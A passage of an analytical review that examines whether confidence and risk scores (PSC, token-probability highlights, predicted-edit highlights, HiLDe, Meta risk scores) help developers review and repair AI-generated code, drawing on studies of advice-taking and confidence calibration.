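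Two or three importance ratings seem to be missing for each snippet. This is odd, because Velasco and colleagues list unanswered questions as one reason for discarding a response, and the attribution and confidence figures are consistent with full groups of 18. The importance question may have had an option such as "not sure", which the researchers treated as no answer.

The groups are small, so the few missing answers make up as much as a sixth of one group, and the paper does not mention them. If the people who skipped the question saw no reason to fix the smell, their group's remaining ratings would overstate the smell's importance.

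### Two attributions that moved in opposite directions

Velasco and colleagues report that the score made participants more likely to see both the unused variable and the redefined built-in as systematic, but their U values conflict with this. U counts the pairs of participants, one from each group, in which one chosen group gave the higher rating. The values for the two smells are 89 and 230, and half the pairs would be 162. If the treatment group's ratings were higher for one smell, they were therefore lower for the other.

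One setting in an older release of SciPy hid the direction of the difference by returning the smaller of the two groups' U values, which can never exceed half the number of pairs (162 here). Four values in the published table are above 162, so Velasco and colleagues can't have used that setting throughout. Each value must belong to a particular group, and which group depends on the order in which the analyst entered the two groups.

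Both results for the unused argument and the importance result for the redefined built-in are also significant. All three have a U well below 162, and the text describes them as increases. A low U therefore seems to mean that people who saw the score gave higher ratings. If so, the text is right about the unused variable but wrong about the redefined built-in, which participants thought less likely to be systematic when they saw its score.

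Alternatively, the analyst may have entered the groups in reverse for that one comparison, or the table may have a misprint. Reversing the groups would turn 230 into 94 and leave the *p*-value unchanged, so the published numbers can't rule out a reversal. The survey's analysis notebook would show the order of the groups.

### How large the changes were

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives an effect size. For the unused argument's confidence rating, this is 67.5/324, or 0.21. A randomly chosen participant who did not see the score therefore has a 21% chance of being more confident than a randomly chosen participant who did, counting ties as half. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

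The next table gives this chance for all 15 comparisons, always for the participant who saw the score. The values rest on the assumption that the order of the groups was the same throughout. The importance column is approximate because it is based on the reduced group sizes.

| Smell | Attribution | Importance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old string notation | 57% | 47% | 58% |
| Dangerous default | 42% | 52% | 47% |
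| Unused argument | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| Unused variable | 73% | 58% | 53% |
| Redefined built-in | 29% | 73% | 48% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 57% |

The average for attribution is 50%, so there was no general shift towards calling smells systematic. Two smells moved up, two moved down and one did not change. If the analyst did reverse the groups for the redefined built-in, that smell's figure becomes 71% and the average rises to 59%.

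An informative score should raise some attributions and lower others, so participants may have used the score even though the average was 50%. If the unused variable had a high score and the redefined built-in a low one, participants would have been right to shift their attributions for the two in opposite directions.

The largest effect in the table is that seeing the score made developers considerably more confident about the unused argument. It is also the hardest effect to see as an improvement, because the two groups' attributions of that defect did not differ at all (U = 162, exactly the value expected under the null hypothesis). The extra confidence would be helpful if the control group had been right but needlessly hesitant, and harmful if they were unsure because the question was hard to answer.

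Importance and attribution did not change together either. Developers shown the score considered the unused argument more important but not more systematic. They considered the unused variable more systematic, with no clear increase in importance. The redefined built-in is the only smell for which both changed significantly, and they may have changed in opposite directions. So the results give little support to the idea that the score changes developers' priorities because it first leads them to believe the model will repeat a smell.

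All these figures are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals are 64% to 94% for the 79% figure and 56% to 89% for the unused variable's 73%. Effects selected for being statistically significant in a small sample also tend to be overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

The ten results above 0.05 are just as uncertain, because the test may have missed real effects. With 18 people per group, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true figure is about 76% or more. It would usually miss a true figure of 60%, which could matter to a team that reviews a lot of code. Velasco and colleagues conclude that the score's impact varied by type of smell, but some of that variation will be noise.

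Analyzing each participant's five ratings together would have used the data better. A single model of all the attribution ratings that accounted for differences between people and between snippets would need one test per question instead of five. It would also show whether the effect differed between smells.

### What else differed between the groups

Even a solid difference between the groups might not come from the score. Velasco and colleagues do not say how they decided who received which version of the survey. Without random assignment, the groups could differ by more than chance in experience and in their views of AI, for example if one version circulated mostly among academics and the other among people in industry. Velasco and colleagues collected this background information but do not compare the groups on it.

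Such differences probably don't explain the confidence result. If people in the treatment group were generally more confident, they would have been more confident about all five smells, but the other four figures range from 47% to 58%. Only a difference specific to unused arguments could explain it, such as the treatment group having more members who had worked with frameworks that require such arguments.

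The paper and its code repository, WM-SEMERU's *Code Smells in AI4SE*, also give conflicting accounts of what the control group saw. According to the paper, both groups saw a description of the smell and only the treatment group saw the score. According to the repository, the control form showed snippets "without explicit code smell annotations" and the treatment form included "additional information or highlighting related to code smells". The repository describes the statistical analysis as a test of how such annotations affect judgement, and it doesn't mention PSC in connection with the survey.

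If the repository's description is right, the study compared developers who had help finding the smell with developers who had none. Pointing out an unused argument would by itself make people more confident about it and more inclined to fix it, so the score might have contributed nothing.

The paper's description is more plausible because it is more detailed and because the questions refer to "this code smell", which would confuse participants if the survey had not told them about one. The repository's summary may just be loosely worded, but the two descriptions differ on the most important feature of the experiment. WM-SEMERU lists both survey forms (`control.pdf` and `treatment.pdf`) and the analysis notebook among its files, so readers can check which description is correct.

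Even by the paper's account, the treatment group's form included an explanation of PSC as well as the score. Explaining that a score measures a model's tendency to produce a smell introduces the idea that models have such tendencies, which may have made participants more willing to call a smell systematic, whatever the score was.

The two extra questions could also have had an effect. If they came after each snippet, as the paper implies, participants had to explain how the score had influenced them before moving on to the next. Asking this presupposed that the score had influenced them, and would have drawn their attention to it. People who expect to justify a judgement may also think about it more carefully.

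A third group could have separated these effects by seeing the same explanation and extra questions but a meaningless score, such as one taken at random from another snippet. If this group's answers shifted as much as the treatment group's, the cause would be the presence of a number or the explanation. Only a difference between the two groups' answers would show that developers had used the information in PSC, and the experiment could not measure that difference without the third group.

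### Attribution without a right answer

The study's most serious limitation is that it lacks recurrence counts for the five smells. Without them, nobody can calculate participants' sensitivity or response bias, or tell whether someone who changed their answer from "accidental" to "systematic" became more or less accurate.

Neither the type of smell nor its PSC can replace those counts. An unused argument may be systematic with one prompt and incidental with another. No one has shown that PSC predicts recurrence, so a participant who followed the score might have classified defects incorrectly as a result.

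The missing counts would have been fairly easy to obtain by generating 20 new programs for each of the five snippets and running Pylint on all 100. The programs would need to come from the same model and prompt as the original code, if a model produced it. The description of the survey includes neither the model nor the prompt, and most of the other tests in the same paper used functions that people had written.

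Counts would also have answered the 2024 question of whether PSC matches developers' expectations. The control group is more useful for this because its members formed their expectations without seeing the score. One could compare their attributions with the PSC and with each smell's true recurrence rate. Five snippets are too few for a precise answer, but the comparison would at least show whether developers' attributions and the score pointed to the same smells as the most systematic.

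### Systematic, intentional or accidental

The attribution question also combines recurrence with intent, and the alternative in brackets makes this problem worse. In ordinary speech, an accident is something nobody intended, so participants who saw the smell as an unintended habit could have given a low rating because it was "accidental", even though they expected to see it again.

The score may have affected the two meanings differently. A developer who learns that a model was 90% confident in a line may conclude that the model wrote it "intentionally" and give a higher rating, without expecting the smell to recur more often. For the unused variable, the published data fit this explanation and a change in expected recurrence equally well.

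The importance question has a milder version of the same fault. It reminded everyone that similar issues might reappear, so even the control group was thinking about recurrence when rating importance. This could have narrowed the difference between the groups, because the score was partly meant to make developers consider recurrence.

Developers could instead have been asked how many of the model's next 20 programs would contain the code smell. That question would have avoided both problems because it doesn't refer to intention or accident.

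### The scores on display

The paper does not report the five scores that participants saw, although they affect how every result should be interpreted. If the unused variable had a PSC of 0.9, the rise in how often it was attributed to habit suggests that participants read a high score as a sign of habit, as the researchers intended. If its PSC was 0.2, the same rise means that they misread the score or responded to something else.

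The only clue is indirect. Velasco and colleagues tested whether PSC remains stable after small edits to the code, and they report average relative scores for 41 types of smell, including at least four of the five in the survey.

| Smell | Average relative PSC | Significant changes in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Old string notation | 0.88 | None |
| Unused variable | 0.43 | Attribution |
| Unused argument | 0.27 | Importance and confidence |
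| Dangerous default | 0.03 | None |

If the survey's scores were similar to these, participants' ratings had no simple relationship to them. Showing the score produced no detectable change in any of the three ratings for the smell with by far the highest score. Participants rated the unused argument as more important when they saw its score, which would have been well below the 0.5 threshold. That would contradict the written comments, in which participants described low scores as reassuring.

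The scores shown in the survey may have been quite different from these averages, which come from human-written functions. Individual snippets vary widely around the averages, and the paper doesn't say whether participants saw the relative, mean or median score. A short span can have a median close to 1 even when its relative score is low.

A score's effect could also depend on what the developer already thought. A PSC of 0.6 might seem high to someone who thought the smell was a one-off mistake and low to someone who had seen it often. The survey didn't measure these prior beliefs, and comparing two groups of different people can't recover them. A study could show each developer the code, record their attribution, and only then reveal the score, to see who changed their mind and whether they moved towards the score.

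## Do confidence highlights help programmers find and fix errors?

Repairs are easier to score than judgments about what caused a defect, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Researchers have therefore been able to test more directly whether a confidence signal helps programmers find and fix errors.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two kinds of highlight with unhighlighted code. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each worked on three short Python tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. For each task, they had ten minutes to correct a faulty program that OpenAI's Codex model had written in June 2022, and they could run a set of tests at any time.

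Each participant did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Highlighting low-probability tokens assumes that a low probability indicates a possible error.

To predict edits, the researchers first had nine other programmers correct the same programs, with six working on each. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or commented it out. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters across the three programs. They then set the threshold for generation probability at 0.694 to highlight about as much text (205 characters).

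That threshold is high for a warning. A token with a probability of 0.6 would count as improbable even though it must be the most likely token, since no other token can have a probability above 0.4.

### An extra zero

One of the tasks asked for a function that writes a whole number in base 7, where ten is written as 13 (one seven and three ones). Codex's program added an unwanted 0 to every answer. This invented function has the same fault:

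```python
def to_base7(num):
    if num == 0:
        return "0"
    return to_base7(num // 7) + str(num % 7)
```

The function calls itself on smaller numbers until it reaches zero, where it returns "0". That "0" ends up at the front of the answer, so ten comes out as 013.

In the study, the edit highlights marked only the faulty 0 in Codex's program. The improbable-token highlights marked words such as `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, all of which were correct.

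The invented function illustrates a possible reason. Its second line could begin by testing for zero, creating an empty string or starting a loop, and all three can lead to a correct program. The model divides its probability among these options, so the probability of `if` may well fall below 0.694. But after `if num == 0` and `return`, the token that causes the error, "0", is highly probable because zero in base 7 is 0.

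Codex answered another task largely in Ruby instead of Python. It used Ruby's `end` and lower-case `true`, neither of which works in Python, and the improbable-token highlights missed both. Once a model has started in the wrong language, it should predict more of that language. On the third task, these highlights caught one of the two errors.

### Speed, tests and edits

The table gives the main results. The last two rows show how many of the tokens selected by each method programmers left unchanged when they saw the highlights and when they didn't.

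| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Selected tokens left unchanged, highlights shown | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Selected tokens left unchanged, highlights not shown | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner with the edit highlights than with the improbable-token highlights (*p* = 0.003). They also finished sooner with the edit highlights than with no highlights, but this difference was smaller and not quite significant (*p* = 0.066). Highlighting improbable tokens made no clear difference to speed compared with no highlights.

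The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.145), although the conditions ranked in the same order on all three tasks. The share of tests passed is also largely a second measure of speed, because many participants ran out of time and, on two of the three tasks, everyone who finished in time passed every test. About 70% of participants ran out of time with no highlights or with improbable-token highlights, compared with 44% with edit highlights.

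Programmers' edits give the clearest evidence that one kind of highlight changed what they did. Programmers left unchanged 73.9% of the tokens highlighted as improbable, but only 35.3% of those highlighted as likely edits. Much of that gap exists because the likely edits contained more errors. The last row of the table allows for this difference. Highlighting likely edits reduced the share of those tokens left unchanged by 18 percentage points, while highlighting improbable tokens reduced the corresponding share by only 3.

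### Something close to an answer key

The study's main limitation is that the edit predictions came from people who had already corrected the same programs, so the edit highlights were close to an answer key. The results show what a very good signal could do, but no existing tool has such a signal for new code.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general edit model on coding assistants' records of how programmers change suggested code. These records mix real errors with matters of taste, such as variable names, and omit any error that programmers fail to notice. A tool trained on them would therefore not flag a defect that a model often repeats and reviewers usually overlook.

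Even the near-ideal highlights could not mark missing code. Deleting the highlighted 0 in the base 7 task was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed on one untested case. In the invented function, that case is zero, for which the "corrected" version returns an empty string. Three of the nine participants with edit highlights submitted a program with this gap, as did three of ten with improbable-token highlights and two of eleven with none, so the highlights didn't clearly make the mistake more common. But several participants said they took the absence of a highlight to mean that the code was correct.

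In interviews after the tasks, the researchers showed participants other designs. Almost all participants disliked seeing exact probabilities, which they found hard to interpret, and some preferred darker or lighter shading. One said that 80% and 90% would not feel very different. Participants also objected to a single score for a whole program because it wouldn't help them find the error. The objection to exact probabilities applies to PSC, but the objection to a single score doesn't, because Pylint has already located the smell.

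### Highlighting important choices

Finding the right line is of limited use to programmers who can't tell whether it is wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged whether assertions (conditions that a program should meet) were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Poor explanations of what the code did made their judgements less accurate.

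*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives programmers more information than a highlight. The team started with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. They found that entropy alone marked too much, including variable names and the wording of debug messages, and missed places where the model confidently called a popular but unsuitable function.

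HiLDe therefore checks what would have happened if the model had chosen differently. At each step, it takes the other likely tokens and has the model continue the line from each one. A second model then compares each continuation with the original, explains the difference and rates its importance from 0 to 1. HiLDe adjusts the entropy according to these ratings, so only a handful of consequential choices remain highlighted. A programmer can click on a highlighted choice, read about the alternatives and switch to one of them.

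Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, used HiLDe for two tasks and an ordinary assistant with the same underlying model for two others. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. Participants' programs had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a reduction of 31% (*p* = 0.01). Participants also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds compared with 36.

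The study can't show how much the highlights contributed, because HiLDe also added alternatives and explanations. The benefit did not come simply from having a choice, since the ordinary assistant offered up to five complete versions of each suggestion.

One of the vulnerabilities looks like a systematic defect. Every program written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. In the session logs, that assistant suggested only SHA-256, a function so fast that an attacker can try huge numbers of passwords. It also never added a salt, random data that makes such attacks harder. HiLDe offered safer functions that the model had ranked lower.

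When the ordinary assistant's alternatives all followed the same pattern, five participants wrongly concluded that the pattern was standard practice or the only right way. A reviewer who reasons like this will correctly recognise that the model repeats a pattern, but will trust the code more because of it.

HiLDe can offer only alternatives to which the model assigns a high probability. In a task about restricting access to a folder, every HiLDe solution still let an attacker get out of the folder through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Participants often picked a better check from the alternatives, but none used the function that resolves such links.

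### Estimating which lines need repair

An edit predictor that works on new code needs reliable examples of which parts of a program were wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025) produced them automatically in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write programs for 1,775 problems and ran hidden tests on them. When a program failed, they gave it to two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, along with details of the failure and a correct solution if one existed. They kept the repair that changed the fewest lines among those that passed all the tests. If neither model succeeded, they compared the program with the correct solution instead.

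Every line that the repair changed counts as wrong, and the rest count as correct. This avoids both weaknesses of records of human edits, because the repairs exclude most changes made for taste and the tests can expose errors that a programmer would overlook. The method can also register missing code, because a token counts as wrong if the repair inserts something right before it. But 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs had no usable repair, so the data leave out many of the hardest failures.

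Gros and Devanbu then tested four ways of estimating the chance that a line is correct:

- The lowest generation probability of any token in the line.
- Agreement among samples. The model writes five more programs at a temperature of 0.8, and a token's score is the share of them that retain it.
- The model's own rating of each line, which it gives when asked.
- A probe, a small classifier that works from the internal state of a model as it processes the code.

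They judged the estimates mainly by the Brier skill score:

$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-o_i)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability that line *i* is correct, *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the line is correct and 0 if not, and *q* is the overall share of correct lines. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, a score of 0 means they are no more accurate than assigning *q* to every line, and a negative score means they are less accurate than that. If 80% of lines are correct, assigning 80% to every line gives a mean squared error of 0.16, and a skill score of 0.19 corresponds to an error of about 0.13.

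The table shows the results for lines written by GPT-4o. Rescaling is the same kind of adjustment to known results that Spiess and colleagues made. The last column covers only functions from popular open-source projects, the most realistic part of the data.

| Estimate | Calibration error before rescaling | Skill before | Skill after | Skill after, real projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.29 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
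| Agreement among five samples | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Model's own rating | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Token probability did worst overall. Rescaling reduced its calibration error to 0.01, but mostly by giving nearly every line the average rate. The probes did best when their training data included similar problems. The last column shows probes trained only on artificial exercises, which lost most of their advantage. Agreement among samples worked best on the real projects, but it required generating each program five more times.

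Other work supports the poor result for token probability. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that four open models often wrote incorrect programs with about as much token-level confidence as correct ones. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* compared five methods and found that those needing only one pass through the model correlated weakly with correctness.

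Gros and Devanbu did not test whether their estimates help programmers. They cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that programmers would benefit, but the highlights in that experiment were much more accurate than Gros and Devanbu's estimates. Their estimates have a skill score of 0.19, so highlights based on them would mark many correct lines and miss many faulty ones.

### Bug predictions at Google

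Long before language models wrote code, companies tried showing developers predictions of where bugs would occur. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (2013), Lewis, Lin and colleagues first asked volunteer developers at Google about the results of existing algorithms, one of which ranked files by how many bugs developers had already fixed in them. They then deployed an improved version of that algorithm across the company and found "no identifiable change in developer behavior".

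Lewis and colleagues drew three requirements from conversations with developers, which Peters (2013) lists in a review of *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*: a prediction should lead to an action, the reason for it should be obvious, and it should favour files that are causing problems now. The deployed version met the last two. Lewis and colleagues attributed its failure to not meeting the first, because the flag didn't tell developers what to do about a file. Fixing another bug there would not obviously help, since the file had been flagged because of past fixes.

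Remarks on Boyter's blog (2015), apparently by one of the researchers, suggest that automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, are more promising.

### Risk scores at Meta

In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 36% of developers reported assessing the risk of a change to decide how much attention to give it. Meta calculates this risk automatically, using a language model trained on past code changes labeled 1 if they were risky and 0 if not. The model predicts the label for each new change, and the probability of the token "1" is the risk score. Like PSC, this score is a generation probability, but training has tied that token to a specific outcome, an incident after release.

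*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes among the riskiest 5%. About half went through the usual review. For the other half, the software assigned an extra reviewer and showed the author a dialog box if they tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors could bypass the dialog box by giving a reason.

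The new process increased the number of comments by 6% and the number of changes that authors abandoned by 13%. It also led to an almost 10% increase in the share of changes whose final version was below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to releasing it rose by less than 0.5%.

None of these outcomes is a count of defects or incidents. An extra reviewer will naturally add comments, and the final risk score comes from the same model that flagged the change. Developers had a reason to rework a change until its score fell, because they could then skip the extra approval. Some of this reworking may have made the code safer, but some may only have lowered the score.

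The trial also can't isolate the effect of seeing a risk warning. High-risk changes at Meta carry a warning that highlights the suspicious code, but the only differences described between the two groups are the reviewer and the dialog box, so both groups may have seen the warning.

Meta also uses the score to decide which changes need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which reviews and releases some low-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. This is closer to the automated use proposed after the Google study, since nobody has to interpret a score.

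### What each signal predicts

These signals predict different things, even though they can all look like measures of confidence or risk. The studies also measured different outcomes. The table includes the PSC experiment as well.

| Signal | What it predicts or describes | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSC (Velasco and colleagues) | How predictable the text of a known smell is | Developers' ratings | Some ratings changed |
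| Improbable tokens (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Where the model might have written something else | Speed, tests and edits | No clear benefit |
| Likely edits (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | What programmers will change | Speed, tests and edits | Faster than with improbable tokens, more targeted edits |
| HiLDe (Anaya González and colleagues) | Where another likely choice would matter | Vulnerabilities and time | Fewer vulnerabilities, slower acceptance |
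| Line estimates (Gros and Devanbu) | Which lines need repair | Accuracy of the estimates | Modest accuracy, no test with users |
| Google's flag (Lewis and colleagues) | Which files are prone to bugs | Developers' behaviour | No identifiable change |
| Meta's risk score (Paraspatki and colleagues) | Which changes will cause incidents | Review activity and final scores | More comments, lower scores |

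None of these signals predicts whether a model will repeat a defect. The edit highlights marked real errors very accurately, but they came from a single Codex program for each task, so they could not show whether Codex would have added the extra zero again in its next program.

Agreement among samples is the signal that comes closest to distinguishing systematic from incidental defects, because it already involves running the model again. If a faulty line reappears in all five new programs, the fault is probably systematic, although with so few samples the true rate at which the model produces it could be as low as 57%. Yet Gros and Devanbu's method would give that line its highest confidence score, so a tool that highlighted only low-confidence lines would not mark it.

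## When does a score help with ambiguous cases?

Velasco and colleagues conclude from their survey of 36 developers that PSC is "most useful in ambiguous cases rather than as a universal signal". This is plausible, because a reviewer who already knows the answer has little use for a score. But a score can make an unsure reviewer's attribution more accurate, make the reviewer more confident in it, or both. Extra confidence is useful only if accuracy also rises, and experiments with other kinds of machine advice have often found more confidence without more accuracy.

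### What a hint is worth

In an invented example, a high score appears on 60% of systematic defects and 20% of incidental ones. It is therefore three times as likely for a systematic defect, and a reviewer who sees one should triple the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{systematic}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{incidental}\mid\text{high})}=\frac{0.6}{0.2}\times\frac{P(\text{systematic})}{P(\text{incidental})}$$

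A low score appears on 40% of systematic defects and 80% of incidental ones, so it halves the odds that a defect is systematic. The table shows how three reviewers with different initial beliefs should update them after each score.

| Belief that the defect is systematic | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

A high score shifts the first reviewer's belief by 25 percentage points and the last reviewer's by only 3. The score can change the best answer only for a reviewer whose initial belief is between 25% and 67%, so the last two should answer "systematic" whichever score they see. For the reviewer at 50%, following the score raises the chance of being right from 50% to 70%. Their average confidence in the answer should also rise to 70%, so the increase is justified.

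A worthless score, one that is high equally often for both kinds of defect, should not change anyone's belief. If the reviewer at 50% treats it like the informative score, they will feel 67% or 75% sure of answers that are still right only half the time. The reviewer at 95% can make the same mistake without changing their answer. Ambiguous cases are where a score has the most effect, whether it is good and helps or is worthless and misleads. An experiment that finds larger effects in ambiguous cases has not yet shown whether the score is helping reviewers or misleading them.

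People also misjudge how much a weak signal should change their minds. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), 500 people received signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. They overreacted to signals that should have moved their estimate from 50% to less than 60%, and underreacted to signals that should have moved it to 67% or more. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

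The researchers summarised the pattern as

$$\hat S=0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

where *S* is the true strength of the signal, as the logarithm of its odds, and *Ŝ* is the strength people act on. By this rule, a signal with odds of 3 to 1 moves a 50% belief to 72% instead of 75%, and one with odds of 1.1 to 1 moves it to 53.7% instead of 52.4%. These errors are small, and the rule predicts no reaction at all to a worthless signal. But the experiment gave people what they needed to work out each signal's strength, and developers who see a PSC have no such information.

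### Taking advice on hard questions

Psychologists often study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise their own. They measure the effect as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

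*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) used this method in three preregistered experiments with 1,500 participants, who estimated how many people were in a photograph. Labels attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, participants gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, or 0.08 more after the researchers adjusted for other factors. In all three experiments, difficulty increased the weight of the algorithm's advice more than the weight of the crowd's, by just under 0.04.

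In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, so relying on it was sensible. In the third, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm, so they could partly recognise it. The size of this reduction depended on difficulty. The coefficient (−0.146) suggests that people hardly distinguished good advice from bad on hard photographs, although the paper does not state the direction of this effect.

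Earlier evidence on task difficulty is mixed. Bogert and colleagues mention one experiment in which difficulty did not change people's preference for algorithms and another in which it reduced their reliance on them. Researchers also cite a 2007 paper by Francesca Gino and Don Moore for the claim that people use more advice on hard tasks, but the paper is weak evidence. In Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, a record of who held the data for that paper, Moore reports that a replication did not confirm its results and says he is unsure what to think of its claims.

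*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 48% of the way towards advice when its description suggested high quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. A poor description reduced the influence of advice much less than one might expect. Giving some weight to such advice may still be rational, because the average of two independent guesses is often better than either. When the description was neutral, people also relied more on advice for subjective or uncertain questions than for questions with a clear right answer. A developer judging whether a smell is systematic is in a similar position, because they can't check the answer and don't know how good the score is.

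Even numbers that people have no reason to trust can affect their judgements. In four experiments reported in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary number. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but the numbers still shifted their final judgements.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more to an AI when they were less confident in themselves, although how accurate they believed the AI to be mattered more.

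### When people's confidence moves towards the AI's

A score might change how sure people feel even about judgements they make without it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 people, who used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and gave an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants' own predictions were right about 64% of the time.

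In all three stages, participants gave their own prediction and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer to that question. A change in this first rating therefore had to come from some more general change in how sure they felt, rather than from what they learned about the case.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's. The table shows how far the gap had shrunk since the first stage, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Half the participants received feedback after each question on whether they were right.

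| Stage | All participants | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Alone again | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the last. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was removed, while their accuracy did not change. Feedback weakened this shift in confidence. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

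Moving towards the AI's confidence made most people's own confidence less realistic. When they worked with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it took them further from their own accuracy. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, and this doubles if their confidence rises to 80%. Moving towards the AI's confidence helped the 25 participants who were overconfident and more confident than the AI. The other 44 were underconfident, and a modest rise in confidence would help them too.

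Participants' confidence also became a worse guide to who was accurate. In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (correlation 0.17). The correlation fell to 0.06 when they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither distinguishable from zero.

The experiment has no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice may explain part of the change. Most participants started below 80%, so anything that made them generally more confident would have closed the gap. Each stage also used different questions, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The evidence on calibration comes from comparing participants with one another, not from measuring how each person's calibration error changed between stages.

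People's confidence moved even closer to the AI's after they saw its answer. Among the 90 participants the AI advised, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for first predictions and 3.0 points for final decisions. They initially disagreed with the AI on 31% of questions, and switched to its answer on about three-fifths of those.

PSC estimates a property of the model's text, so it doesn't give developers a direct example to match when they rate their own confidence. But the largest effect in Velasco and colleagues' survey, on the unused argument, was also a difference in confidence with no difference in attribution.

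### Surer but not more accurate

Other experiments have also found that confidence can rise without a matching rise in quality. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one of two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who received the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves, even though the researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. Across both experiments, people who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

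In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%. Extra information about an answer can therefore reassure people without improving their decisions.

People may also react more to a machine that agrees with them than to one that disagrees. *What's the Difference?* (2026) asked people to diagnose an illness before and after an AI gave its own diagnosis. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on the rating scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The drop was small because it averages two opposite reactions. People who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. If developers react the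 same way, even random scores would make them more confident on average, because scores that happened to agree with them would raise their confidence more than the others lowered it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when an AI's certainty was high. Their confidence was more closely related to the AI's certainty than to whether its advice was correct (partial η², a measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness). But the cases an AI is certain about are often easier for people too, which would make them more confident regardless of the AI's certainty.

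### Relying on the AI at the right times

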